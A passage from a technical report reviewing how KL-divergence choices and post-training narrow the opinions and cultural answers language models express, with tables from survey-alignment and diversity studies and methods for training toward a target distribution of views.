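| Skew KL, s = 0.1 | 0.80 ln(0.80/0.98) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.02) | 0.30 |
| Forward KL | 0.80 ln(0.80/1) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0) | infinite |

Skew KL stays finite because the mixture always contains a tenth of the teacher's probability for the missing answer. The loss for dropping the minority view is then only slightly higher than under reverse KL. Reducing s to 0.01 restores some of the penalty, raising skew KL to 0.74. Skewing also removes Dymetman's infinite divergence. If a policy gives wrong answers 1% of the time but otherwise matches a target that gives none, its skew reverse KL with s = 0.1 is only 0.014.

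Skew KL is more stable because it limits how much weight the gradient gives an answer. Under forward KL that weight is p/π, which has no upper limit, while under skew KL it can't exceed (1 − s)/s, or 9 for s = 0.1. The next table shows how strongly each loss pulls a student back toward the same 80/20 target, measured by how fast the loss falls as the log-odds of the minority answer rise. The clipped row uses the limit of 10 that Kruszewski and colleagues put on their pseudo-rewards.

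| Student's share for the minority answer | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward KL | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Forward KL, clipped | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.00001 |
| Skew KL, s = 0.1 | 0.074 | 0.054 | 0.0079 | 0.000008 |
| Reverse KL | 0.073 | 0.032 | 0.0055 | 0.00001 |

Forward KL pushes the student hardest to recover a view when the student has almost stopped expressing it. Clipping and skewing both remove the extreme updates, but they also remove most of the pressure to recover a rare view. Once the view's share of the student's output falls below about 1 in 15,000, skew KL pushes even less than reverse KL. Skew KL is therefore better suited to keeping a minority view that the student still expresses than to restoring one it has lost.

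Distillation has an advantage over f-DPG in this situation. The loss in *DistiLLM* compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for every possible next token, not only the one in the training text. If the teacher would begin its answer with "No" 20% of the time, the student learns from that probability whenever the prompt appears, even if it never generates "No". The student still needs examples that begin with "No" to learn how such an answer continues.

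Ko and colleagues found that s = 0.1 worked best for both skew divergences. According to their analysis, a moderate value helps because very little mixing makes estimates from small batches noisy, while heavy mixing makes the gradient too weak. Their full method trained 2.5 to 4.3 times faster than recent alternatives, but that speedup came largely from reusing the student's stored outputs.

Its successor, *DistiLLM-2* (2025), uses both directions. According to *MTA* (2026), skew KL raises the student's probability for responses the teacher wrote, and skew reverse KL lowers it for poor responses the student wrote. This resembles DPO's treatment of preferred and dispreferred responses. *Validity-Calibrated Reasoning Distillation* (2026) also adopts the two skew divergences, because they are more stable when the teacher and student continue from different partial answers.

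### The closest evidence on views

None of these experiments used a skew or α-divergence to fit survey opinions or cultural answers. Ko and colleagues tested their method on tasks such as following instructions and summarizing text, and Kruszewski and colleagues tested theirs on Lean proofs. It is still an open question how much probability a model trained with either divergence would preserve for a minority opinion.

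Go and colleagues ran the two experiments closest to this report's question, comparing forward KL, reverse KL, Jensen-Shannon and total variation on social bias. In one, GPT-2 small wrote short biographies. The target required half of them to contain more female than male pronouns, and all of them to contain a word related to science. Reverse KL gave the best results, though apparently with lower entropy, and forward KL did worst. This experiment directly tests how well a model fits a chosen frequency, but the frequency is about who the model writes about, not what it says on a disputed question.

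The other experiment concerned how favorably the model wrote about Muslims. Before training, a classifier gave its text about Muslims an average score of 0.385, compared with 0.568 for text about Christians. The target distribution raised the average for Muslims to 0.568. Training increased the ratio of the Muslim score to the Christian score from 0.68 to 0.80, averaged over the four divergences. The average score is a poor measure of the range of views, because uniformly lukewarm text can have the same average as a mixture of admiring and hostile text.

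## What post-training does to expressed opinions and cultural answers

Most evidence about opinions comes from studies in which researchers ask a finished model survey or open-ended questions and compare its answers with the public's or with those of its base model, the version that only continues text. These comparisons fairly consistently show that post-training, meaning everything developers do after the base model, narrows what a model expresses. But no study in this section trained the same model with two different divergence penalties, so none can show that reverse KL causes the narrowing. The closest is an October 2026 experiment that varied the strength of a reverse KL penalty.

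### Survey answers

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in Pew's surveys of U.S. adults. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer letter. They set aside any refusal option, rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and compared the resulting distributions with the answers of the public and of 60 demographic groups.

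They rejected KL divergence for this comparison because it ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a survey answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is closer to the public than one that always answers "not at all", but the KL from the public to either model is infinite. Their score uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how many steps along the scale. With N options, the score is 1 minus this distance divided by N − 1, so a perfect match gets 1.

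Later papers cite OpinionQA as evidence against reverse KL, so it matters how OpenAI trained the models. *Update to mysteries of mode collapse* relays OpenAI's own description. It corrects an earlier essay that had blamed RLHF for the narrow answers of text-davinci-002. OpenAI had in fact trained that model by supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples and on model outputs that raters gave 7 out of 7. Only text-davinci-003 went through RLHF with PPO. The table shows how closely five of the models matched three ideological groups:

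| Model | Training | Very conservative | Moderate | Very liberal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ada | Base | 0.811 | 0.822 | 0.791 |
| davinci | Base | 0.772 | 0.792 | 0.768 |
| text-davinci-001 | Supervised | 0.697 | 0.716 | 0.708 |
| text-davinci-002 | Supervised | 0.734 | 0.763 | 0.761 |
| text-davinci-003 | RLHF | 0.661 | 0.705 | 0.711 |

All three tuned models matched these groups less well than davinci did. The text-davinci-001 model, which had no reinforcement learning, matched moderates and liberals about as poorly as the RLHF model did, so the drop in the score is not specific to RLHF.

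Text-davinci-003 was more certain than the other models, typically giving more than 99% of the probability to a single option. On contentious topics, its answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates. For example, it expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, a rate no group of Democrats reaches. The reverse KL formula predicts this kind of concentration when β is small, so RLHF may well be the cause, though the models also differed in their data and raters. OpinionQA shows that a model trained with RLHF can collapse onto one answer, but because none of the models used a different penalty, it doesn't show that forward KL would have prevented this.

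A model can also raise its score just by spreading its answers across the options. Suppose the public splits 40/30/20/10 over four ordered options. A model that picks options at random scores 0.83, and one that always gives the most common answer scores 0.67. The small base model ada had the highest score with every ideological group, which may reflect evenly spread guesses more than knowledge of public opinion.

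The results by group suggest that the raters influenced the tuned models' opinions. The base models were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate views. OpenAI's tuned models were closer to liberal, well-educated and high-income people, who resemble the crowdworkers OpenAI described in an earlier paper. Almost none of those workers were 65 or older, and people over 65 were among the groups that every model matched poorly. If the raters caused this shift, it isn't an effect of the penalty.

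Santurkar and colleagues also asked the models to answer 500 contentious questions as members of 22 groups. Most models' answers moved somewhat closer to those of the group they were given, but the gaps between groups remained.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) applied the same approach to cross-national surveys, using a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA. The model's default answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking for a particular country's perspective moved the answers toward that country's but sometimes produced stereotypes. Translating the questions didn't reliably bring the answers closer to those of the language's speakers. The experiments used a single preference-trained model, so they don't show what produced its default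 opinions.

### Where variety disappears during training

Following one model through its training gives better evidence about causes. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers release its training data and a copy from every stage. For each prompt in 15 tasks, the researchers sampled 16 outputs and used distances between sentence embeddings to measure how much the final answers differed in meaning.

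Olmo's Think models write out their reasoning before answering, and its Instruct models answer directly. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
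| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | | | −7 | 93% |

Most of the diversity loss came before preference optimization began, during supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning is a forward KL fit to the example answers, so the largest loss in the table occurred under the divergence with a reputation for preserving breadth. This is arguably what forward KL should produce here, because the Think examples came from just two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and a model that closely matches a narrow range of answers will have a narrow range itself. Instruct training started from the narrowed Think model and used examples from more sources, after which the model regained a median of 40% of the lost diversity.

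Instruct lost 23 points under DPO, which has a built-in reverse KL penalty, but Think lost only 4. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think had little left to lose by that stage. DPO can therefore look harmful or harmless depending on the model that supervised fine-tuning produced, so comparing DPO results across papers with different starting models is risky.

The reinforcement learning stage had no KL penalty, and it changed little. Karouzos and colleagues cite RL-Zero when they list removing the penalty as one of the changes that might preserve more variety. But RL-Zero also skipped supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and it was a much weaker model. It solved 50% to 61% of grade-school word problems on the first attempt, while Think solved 93%. Any of these differences could explain its high diversity.

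Diversity losses were especially large on questions of value. On PRISM, which covers contested topics, Think lost 78% of the base model's diversity. Yet a classifier found that Think's answers to the same prompt contradicted one another more than they agreed, while Instruct's did not. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether these contradictions reflected different positions or incoherence, and their measures don't show which views disappeared.

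Variety of wording was an even worse guide. On story-writing prompts, Think's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. This adds to the doubts about the f-DPO comparisons of divergences, which relied largely on measures of wording.

### Different models, similar answers

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) argues that switching to another model often won't give a user a wider range of answers. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the answers formed two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. Min-p sampling barely reduced the similarity, and the paper concludes that developers need to change how they train models.

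Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 newer models and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Of the 750 responses, 80.5% compared time to a river and 18.4% to a sculptor, the next most common metaphor. Some responses offered several metaphors. In data from 43 of the original study's models, 90.2% of responses used rivers and only 3.3% used weaving. The answers were therefore more concentrated than "two clusters" suggests, with one dominant metaphor and a long tail of rarer ones. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

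Schaeffer and colleagues' more important objection is that the baseline is too low. *Artificial Hivemind* treats an embedding similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence and compares it with the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, which is naturally very low. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs exceeded 0.8. The original same-prompt pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some real convergence probably remains. Neither study collected human answers, so neither can show whether models converge more than people do. Most people might also compare time to a river, for example.

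Neither study provides much evidence about divergences, because the models came from many developers with different and often undisclosed training methods. The agreement between models does suggest that their preferences have a common source. A weak penalty can strengthen a model's preference for river metaphors, but the preference itself has to come from the training text, the example answers or the raters. Rarer metaphors also appeared in the default answers, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt increased variety. Sampling the same plain question many times can therefore understate the range of answers a model can produce.

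### Which answers gain and lose

A single diversity score can't show whether a model has stopped producing nonsense or stopped expressing a serious position. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) tracked individual topics in the answers of eight families of open models. They wrote 64 versions of a question about the best way to deal with climate change, sampled 50 answers to each from every model, and sorted the proposals into 48 topics. They then used a statistical model to estimate how post-training changed the odds that an answer mentions each topic, allowing for differences between families and prompts.

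Renewable energy gained the most attention. The odds of mentioning it were about 45 times as high for the larger post-trained models as for the smaller base models. If a smaller base model mentioned it in 10% of answers, a larger post-trained model would mention it in about 83%. This difference combines the effects of post-training and size, but mentions of renewable energy also rose when the two models were about the same size. Nuclear energy, alternative economic systems and socio-political approaches all received less attention.

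Peter and colleagues interpret the shift as a preference for technical fixes over political change. Their results on poverty and homelessness, the second topic, fit that description less well. Proposals for reskilling became more common, but so did proposals for universal basic income, whose odds rose about 27-fold, while proposals for landlord reform and pension reform fell sharply. The shift away from broad social change may also be partly due to the prompts, because many asked for a "concrete" solution in a single sentence, and a post-trained model follows such an instruction more closely than a base model does.

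The study treats each developer's post-training as a whole, so it can't separate the effects of the supervised examples, the preference stage and the penalty. Newer commercial models mentioned nuclear power and carbon pricing more often than the smaller open models did, but mentioned alternative economic systems even less often. How often a model mentions a topic therefore depends on the particular post-training recipe, and probably on what its developers and raters regarded as a good answer.

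Post-training can also narrow the views a model expresses by making its answers more neutral. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training, using 84 unfinished sentences on political and other topics. The base model often took a side. It continued "Medicare for All would" by calling the policy a disaster, and it called abortion access a right. The tuned model answered every political prompt with a neutral description or a list of arguments on both sides. In Llama 2, Lake and colleagues observed the same shift toward answers that cover several views.

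Tam also compared the models' internal activations along a direction that separates Republican from Democratic text. A linear classifier trained on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress had identified this direction in the tuned model. The prompts covered a range of 1.75 along it in the base model and only 0.40 in the tuned one. Because the classifier came from the tuned model, the base model's scores don't reliably indicate partisanship, but the narrower range in the tuned model does show that post-training compressed the differences between prompts.

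When Tam artificially activated internal features linked to partisan rhetoric, the base model's text became partisan but the tuned model's stayed balanced. Tam concludes that training cut the connection between partisan knowledge and output without removing the knowledge. "Cut" seems too strong, since earlier work that Tam cites produced partisan text from the tuned model by pushing it along the whole partisan direction. Llama's post-training combined supervised fine-tuning, selection of the best samples and DPO, and Tam compared only the models before and after all three, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one step.

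A neutral tone doesn't guarantee that an answer covers many views. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) describes a benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues that measures Overton pluralism by how many of the legitimate viewpoints on a question appear in a model's output. This score had a moderate negative correlation with political neutrality. For example, an answer about the phone ban that says only that schools must weigh several factors is neutral, but it leaves out the arguments of both supporters and opponents. The correlation was measured across existing models, so it doesn't show which part of training made some of them bland.

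### Training a model toward one side

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026, *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*) ran the most direct experiments on expressed views. They trained models toward one side of a cultural disagreement, rather than comparing finished models, and tested whether the models could still express the other side when asked.

The researchers used CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers each. The dilemmas cover six dimensions of cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism and comfort with uncertainty versus a desire for structure. One dilemma is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each side, which makes 12 runs per model and setting. They kept all questions about work and family for testing, along with a third of the rest.

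They measured the models' default, steerability and recognition at each stage of training. The default is the share of plain questions on which the model picks the trained side. Steerability is the share on which it picks the matching answer both when told to follow one side's values and when told to follow the other's. Recognition is the share on which it correctly identifies which answer expresses each side. They also had the models answer in their own words, and a judge model scored those answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 is full agreement with the trained side or, in the steering test, with the requested side.

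These are the averages for Llama 3.1. The last column shows the same models after some extra training on recognition questions:

| Measure | Before | After one-sided supervised training | After recognition training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picks trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Recognizes both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Follows both instructions | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Default in own words | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
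| Steerability in own words | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

The one-sided default is unsurprising, since the model was trained to give one-sided answers. The loss of steerability is more troubling. A policy can in principle be one-sided on the plain question and still fully steerable, but a real model uses the same weights for every prompt, and training on plain questions changed how it responded to explicit instructions. The effect was just as strong for work and family questions, which never appeared in training.

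Supervised fine-tuning caused this loss without any divergence penalty. To test the penalty's effect, Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO at four penalty strengths (β), using the same data and amount of training. (They also report penalty strength as its inverse, so some values here are reciprocals of theirs.) The default became almost entirely one-sided at every strength, but steerability and recognition stayed above 80% at β = 2 and fell below 25% at β = 0.05. This is the clearest evidence in the section that the penalty affects access to other views, and it suggests that a strong penalty can preserve a model's ability to express a view it no longer gives by default.

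The RLHF runs on Llama 3.1 showed a similar pattern on multiple-choice questions. The share of default answers that took the trained side rose from 52% at β = 0.2 to 69% at β = 0.05 and about 90% at β = 0.02, and steerability fell faster when the penalty was weaker. The formula for reverse KL explains the default answers well. The reward models' scores for the two answers mostly differed by 0.1 to 0.5. A gap of 0.3 multiplies the reference model's odds by e³⁰⁰ at β = 0.001 but by only 4.5 at β = 0.2, which often isn't enough to overturn a strong initial preference.

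Disagreement among raters did little to prevent a one-sided default. When the researchers reversed the preferred answer on a random 25% of training questions, the reward model still favored the majority side almost everywhere. At β = 0.001, the default was 93% one-sided, about the same as with unanimous labels. With 45% of the labels reversed, it was 70% one-sided. Each question had only one label, so the disagreement was spread across questions, which differs somewhat from the phone ban case. Even so, a 55/45 signal shifted the default noticeably.

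When the models answered in their own words, steerability fell during training and ended lower under the stronger KL penalty (4.31 at β = 0.1) than under the weaker one (5.38 at β = 0.001), the opposite of the multiple-choice result. One possible reason is how the researchers applied the penalty. They rescaled the model's probabilities to cover only the two answer options, so the KL term kept the balance between those options close to the reference model's but did not constrain the probabilities of other responses. At β = 0.1, the trained models gave the two option sentences only 19% of their total probability, and the judge rejected almost a third of the free-text answers as malformed. A penalty over all possible responses, as in ordinary RLHF, might have protected free text better.

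All the penalized runs used reverse KL, and each setting had a single run per dimension and side. The experiments support a claim about the penalty's strength, at least for multiple-choice answers. Whether forward KL would preserve more steerability at a comparable strength is still untested.

### Failing to recognize a view or declining to voice it

When a model doesn't follow an instruction to take the other side, it may be unable to identify the answer that side would give, or it may be able to identify it but answer differently. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures. Their recognition test uses the same question and value description as the steering test, but the model only has to pick the answer that expresses that value. Recognition also failed on most questions where steering failed, so "can't" failures were more common than "won't" failures.

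The recognition score of 11% looks more like a fixed habit than lost knowledge, so "can't" may overstate the problem. To pass either test on a question, the model has to choose correctly for both sides. Independent guesses would score 25%, but a model that always picks the trained side's answer would score zero on both tests.

Llama's free-text answers also show that its ability to take the untrained side weakened considerably but did not disappear. Late in training, it followed both instructions on only 0.7% of multiple-choice questions. When asked to take the untrained side in its own words, it still scored 4.89 on average, slightly on the requested side of neutral, compared with 6.28 before training.

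A short period of training on recognition questions for both sides brought steerability back to 95%, even though it included no steering instructions, and most models kept their one-sided default. Such a fast recovery on unfamiliar questions would be surprising if the earlier training had erased the other view. Dierking and colleagues caution that the recognition and steering prompts are worded alike, so some of the improvement may be transfer between similar tasks.

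A replication with Pew questions weakens the link between recognition and steering. The researchers trained Llama toward the majority positions of very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans, using 719 questions on which the two groups disagreed. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, while recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Before this training, the model could follow instructions on many questions where it failed the recognition test, so a model doesn't need to pass that test to voice a view. It also already gave the liberal group's answer 82% of the time.

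A one-sided default and a loss of steerability are separate problems for developers. Extra training on recognition can restore steerability without changing the default. Changing the default requires a different method, such as the stance-distribution matching that Dierking and colleagues also propose.

### What the tests can miss

Multiple-choice questions force a model to commit to a position, which Tam argues may explain why so many studies find a left-leaning bias. Asked to agree or disagree that the government should regulate corporations more, a model can't answer that there are arguments on both sides, and its forced choices may happen to fall on the progressive side. Open-ended questions allow a balanced answer, but another language model usually has to classify the position it takes, as in the Political Compass test of Soft Preference Learning, and that model makes its own errors.

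Answer letters can also be a poor guide to what a model would write. Dierking and colleagues had some trained models that gave almost no probability to either letter, so the test compared two tiny probabilities. When they checked the six supervised models that still gave the letters at least 80% of the probability, steerability was just as low, at 0.9% or less.

Refusals cause a similar problem. OpinionQA removes the refusal option before rescaling the other answers. If a model declined to discuss the phone ban 98% of the time, supported it 1.6% of the time and opposed it 0.4% of the time, its rescaled answers would appear to match the public's 80/20 split perfectly. The OpenAI and AI21 models rarely refused in this format, with rates as low as 1% to 2%, but models may behave differently in conversation.

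The opinion a model expresses also depends on how the question is worded. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, asked six models about 12 topics, phrasing each statement both normally and in the negative. Some models tended to agree with whatever they read, and this agreement bias varied a lot between models. Suppose a model agrees with banning phones 80% of the time and agrees with not banning them 60% of the time. The first wording alone suggests 80% support for a ban, but the second implies only 40%, so averaging the two gives 60%.

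One of the six, DolphinMixtral, is a version of Mixtral that its developers retrained to remove alignment and allow more varied opinions. On some topics it tended to agree regardless of the wording. A model with less safety training can therefore look more varied across questions while mostly agreeing with whatever each one states.

### Other causes of narrowing

Among explanations other than the penalty, supervised data has the most support. It accounts for most of the loss in Olmo 3, and in Dierking and colleagues' experiments it removed steerability without any preference optimization. In a smaller example, Brockers and colleagues fine-tuned Mixtral on 725 Telegram messages about climate change at each of five levels of agreement, and the position the model drifted toward in discussions changed with the data.

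Raters are another likely cause, since the reward determines which side gains whatever the penalty. Safety training may narrow views differently, by making the model stop taking sides. Tam's results are consistent with this, but no one has separated the effect of safety training in them from that of ordinary preference data.

Finally, shared text could make models similar before post-training. Santurkar and colleagues found that base models from two companies matched mostly the same demographic groups, probably because both were trained on snapshots of the internet. Developers add to the overlap when they fine-tune on outputs from other companies' models, as with Olmo's Instruct data, which includes answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

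## Training toward a chosen distribution of views

A developer who wants a model to oppose the phone ban in 20% of its answers can train toward that figure directly, instead of choosing a penalty and hoping it preserves roughly the right share. The figure can come from a survey, counts in a dataset or the developer's own judgment. Methods of this kind differ mostly in how they measure which views the policy currently expresses.

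### Fine-tuning on survey frequencies

Multiple-choice surveys make a model's distribution of views easy to measure, because developers can compare its probabilities for the answer letters directly with people's answers. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models this way on a dataset called SubPOP. Its training set has 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, with the weighted answers of 22 groups of U.S. adults, such as Southerners, Republicans and college graduates. Each prompt names a group and asks a question. The loss is the forward KL, KL(p_H‖π), between the group's answer shares p_H and the model's probabilities π, averaged over groups and questions. It has no reward term and no penalty for moving away from a reference model. For example, Pew found 57% support among adults under 30 on a question about phones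 in class, so the loss on that prompt is lowest when the model gives support a probability of 57%.

Suh and colleagues tested the models on OpinionQA, whose Pew surveys they had kept out of training, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. They measured the Wasserstein distance between the models' answer distributions and the respondents'. For a yes-or-no question, a distance of 0.1 means the model's share for "yes" is off by 10 percentage points.

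| Model | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal probability for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama-2-7B, prompted | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, prompted | 0.308 | 0.383 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, fine-tuned | 0.109 | 0.148 |
| Llama-3-70B, prompted | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3-70B, fine-tuned | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resampled human respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

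After fine-tuning, the distance between Llama-2-7B's answer distribution and that of survey respondents on OpinionQA was about halfway between the distance for uniform guessing and the distance expected from sampling error alone. The paper reports that fine-tuning reduced the distance by 32% to 46% compared with the best baseline, but the averages it prints give 32% to 40%.

Before survey training, the chat model, which had already been through RLHF, was further from the public's distribution of answers than a uniform guess because it put most of its probability on one answer letter. Survey training largely reversed this narrowing on OpinionQA's Pew-style questions, closing nearly all of the gap between the chat model and the base model, but it was less effective on the General Social Survey.

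When Suh and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on the same questions with different targets and losses, the choice of target affected the results far more than the choice of loss. Training only on each group's most common answer gave a Wasserstein distance of 0.163 on OpinionQA, barely better than prompting. Copying each answer into the data in proportion to its frequency, with 100 copies per question, gave 0.107, almost the same as training directly on the share of the group that chose each answer. Using Wasserstein distance as the loss gave about the same Wasserstein distance on validation questions as using forward KL.

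*CultureLLM* (2024) and *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) both fine-tune on the World Values Survey to match the views of cultures or countries. According to Suh and colleagues, *CultureLLM* trains on the single most probable answer. A model trained that way can learn the most common answer in a country without learning how many people there disagree with it.

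SubPOP's gains extended to groups that were absent from training, closing an average of 43% of the gap between prompting and resampled respondents. The gain was smaller for some groups, such as people whose race Pew records as "other" (28%). The fine-tuned model also responded to the group label in the prompt, since its predictions for one level of education fit that level better than they fit distant ones. But the prompt always includes a group label and a list of options. The loss does not measure how the model responds when a user asks a question without naming a group, or what it would write in a paragraph-length reply.

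Spectrum Tuning, which Sorensen, Newman and colleagues proposed in 2025, takes its target from the prompt instead of a table of shares. Dierking and colleagues describe its data as tasks in which a model sees a few of a person's answers and must answer the next question as that person would. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues also found that released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models across many tasks. Learning from examples in the prompt suits steering toward unfamiliar people, but it doesn't specify what the model should say when the prompt contains no examples.

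### Stating a belief before answering

A chatbot has to write text, and text is harder to count than letters. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, get around this by having the model announce its position first. In their method, Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), the model writes a special belief token and a short label, such as "somewhat good job", followed by a response that expresses that belief. For a belief b with target share p*(b), the loss is

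$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(b \mid x),\, p^*(b \mid x)\big) \;-\; \log \pi(b \mid x) \;+\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w, y_l \mid x, b).$$

The first term moves the belief token's probabilities toward the target. Yao and colleagues write the policy first in the divergence but don't specify its direction. The second term is ordinary supervised training on beliefs that appear in the data at the target frequencies, which makes it a forward KL fit. The third is DPO with the belief treated as part of the prompt.

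Conditioning on the belief removes the conflict between raters. In ordinary DPO, supporters and opponents of the phone ban push the same two probabilities in opposite directions, and the larger group prevails. In GDPO, the model states a belief first and learns to prefer text that matches it. It can learn both groups' preferences because each applies in a different context, and the first two terms determine how often each context occurs.

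To test this, Yao and colleagues took survey questions from GlobalOpinionQA and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them as conversation and write a response for every answer option. They trained a separate model for each of three countries, using the share of that country's respondents who chose each answer as the target. The table gives the results for Pythia-2.8B. The distance is based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's beliefs and the target, and the last three columns show how often GPT-4o found the announced belief in the text that followed.

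| Training | Distance, U.S. | Distance, Pakistan | Distance, South Africa | Text matches, U.S. | Text matches, Pakistan | Text matches, South Africa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised | 0.122 | 0.126 | 0.137 | 47% | 44% | 44% |
| DPO | 0.352 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 47% | 39% | 47% |
| GDPO | 0.068 | 0.083 | 0.087 | 58% | 57% | 59% |

Supervised training already brought the model fairly close to the target distribution, and DPO undid most of that gain. GDPO cut the supervised model's distance from the target by a third or more. In a second test, which used real movie reviews and treated the star rating as the belief, GDPO again had the smallest distance and the best agreement between rating and review.

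The last three columns are less reassuring, because even under GDPO the text failed to express the announced belief in about four cases out of ten. Suppose a model announces opposition to the phone ban 20% of the time, and its text agrees with the announcement 58% of the time. Only about 12% of its answers would both announce opposition and argue against the ban. The models were small and old, and a current one would probably follow its own announcement more reliably, but the example shows that a model can announce views in the right proportions without expressing them in those proportions in its text.

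GDPO also needs data in which every response is labeled with the belief it expresses. Most preference datasets lack these labels, so Yao and colleagues suggest using a stance classifier to add them.

### Moving a 95/5 model to 60/40

Neither of these methods lets a developer optimize an unrelated reward, such as helpfulness, and set the mix of views separately. Dierking and colleagues, who also ran the experiments on one-sided training, propose an objective that does. Let p_π(s) be the share of the policy's responses that express view s, and q(s) the share the developer wants. With J(π) again standing for expected reward minus the reverse KL penalty toward the reference model, the objective is

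$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(p_\pi\,\|\,q) \le \varepsilon,$$

where ε is the tolerance. The constraint is a reverse KL fit.

Maximizing J(π) means minimizing KL(π‖π*), where π* is the policy that standard training would ideally reach, so the best policy is the closest one to π* that meets the constraint. Like any reverse KL over responses, this divergence splits into a part for the views and a part for the responses within each view:

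$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) = \mathrm{KL}(p_\pi\,\|\,p_{\pi^*}) + \sum_s p_\pi(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

The constraint restricts only the shares of the views. The policy can thus reduce the second part to zero by copying π* within each view, whatever shares it needs. This gives the main theorem:

$$\pi(y) = \pi^*(y)\,\frac{p_\pi(s)}{p_{\pi^*}(s)},$$

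where s is the view that y expresses. Every response that expresses the same view has its probability multiplied by the same number.

Suppose standard training leaves a model that supports the phone ban 95% of the time, and the developer wants 60/40 with no tolerance. If the model has two arguments on each side, the probabilities change as follows:

| Response | Standard training | Multiplier | After matching |
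| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supports: phones distract students | 57% | 0.60/0.95 = 0.63 | 36% |
| Supports: phones enable bullying | 38% | 0.63 | 24% |
| Opposes: parents need contact in emergencies | 4% | 0.40/0.05 = 8 | 32% |
| Opposes: families should decide | 1% | 8 | 8% |

The two supporting arguments stay in a ratio of 3 to 2, and the two opposing ones in a ratio of 4 to 1. The change lowers J by β times KL(q‖p_{π*}), which is 0.56β here.

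Splitting a response into several paraphrases with the same reward and the same total reference probability would not change each view's share. That is an advantage over Soft Preference Learning with a high entropy weight, which favors views with more wordings, and over MARA, which equalizes responses instead of views. But keeping the distribution of responses within each view also preserves its flaws. If standard training has reduced the opposing case to one weak argument, the model will repeat that argument eight times as often.

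A tolerance that looks small can still leave the policy far from the target. The 95/5 policy has a divergence of 0.33 from the 60/40 target, and with a tolerance of 0.05, training can stop when opposition reaches about 25%, short of the 40% target.

Developers can replace the constraint with a penalty, κ KL(p_π‖q), where κ is its weight. The best shares then lie between those of standard training and the target:

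$$p_\pi(s) \propto p_{\pi^*}(s)^{\beta/(\beta+\kappa)}\; q(s)^{\kappa/(\beta+\kappa)}.$$

In the example, opposition gets 16% when κ equals β, 35% when κ is 10β, and 39% when κ is 100β.

This second penalty keeps a view from vanishing just because the penalty toward the reference model is weak. As β goes to zero with κ fixed, the shares approach

$$p_\pi(s) \propto q(s)\,e^{M(s)/\kappa},$$

where M(s) is the highest reward of any response that expresses view s. This is the familiar reverse KL formula, with the target in place of the reference model and κ in place of β, and it has the same weakness. With a reward gap of log 4 and a 60/40 target, opposition gets 37% at κ = 10, 14% at κ = 1 and less than one in a million at κ = 0.1. A developer therefore has to set κ with the reward gaps in mind. Dierking and colleagues don't test the opposite direction, KL(q‖p_π), which would grow without limit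 as a view disappeared.

### Training with a judge

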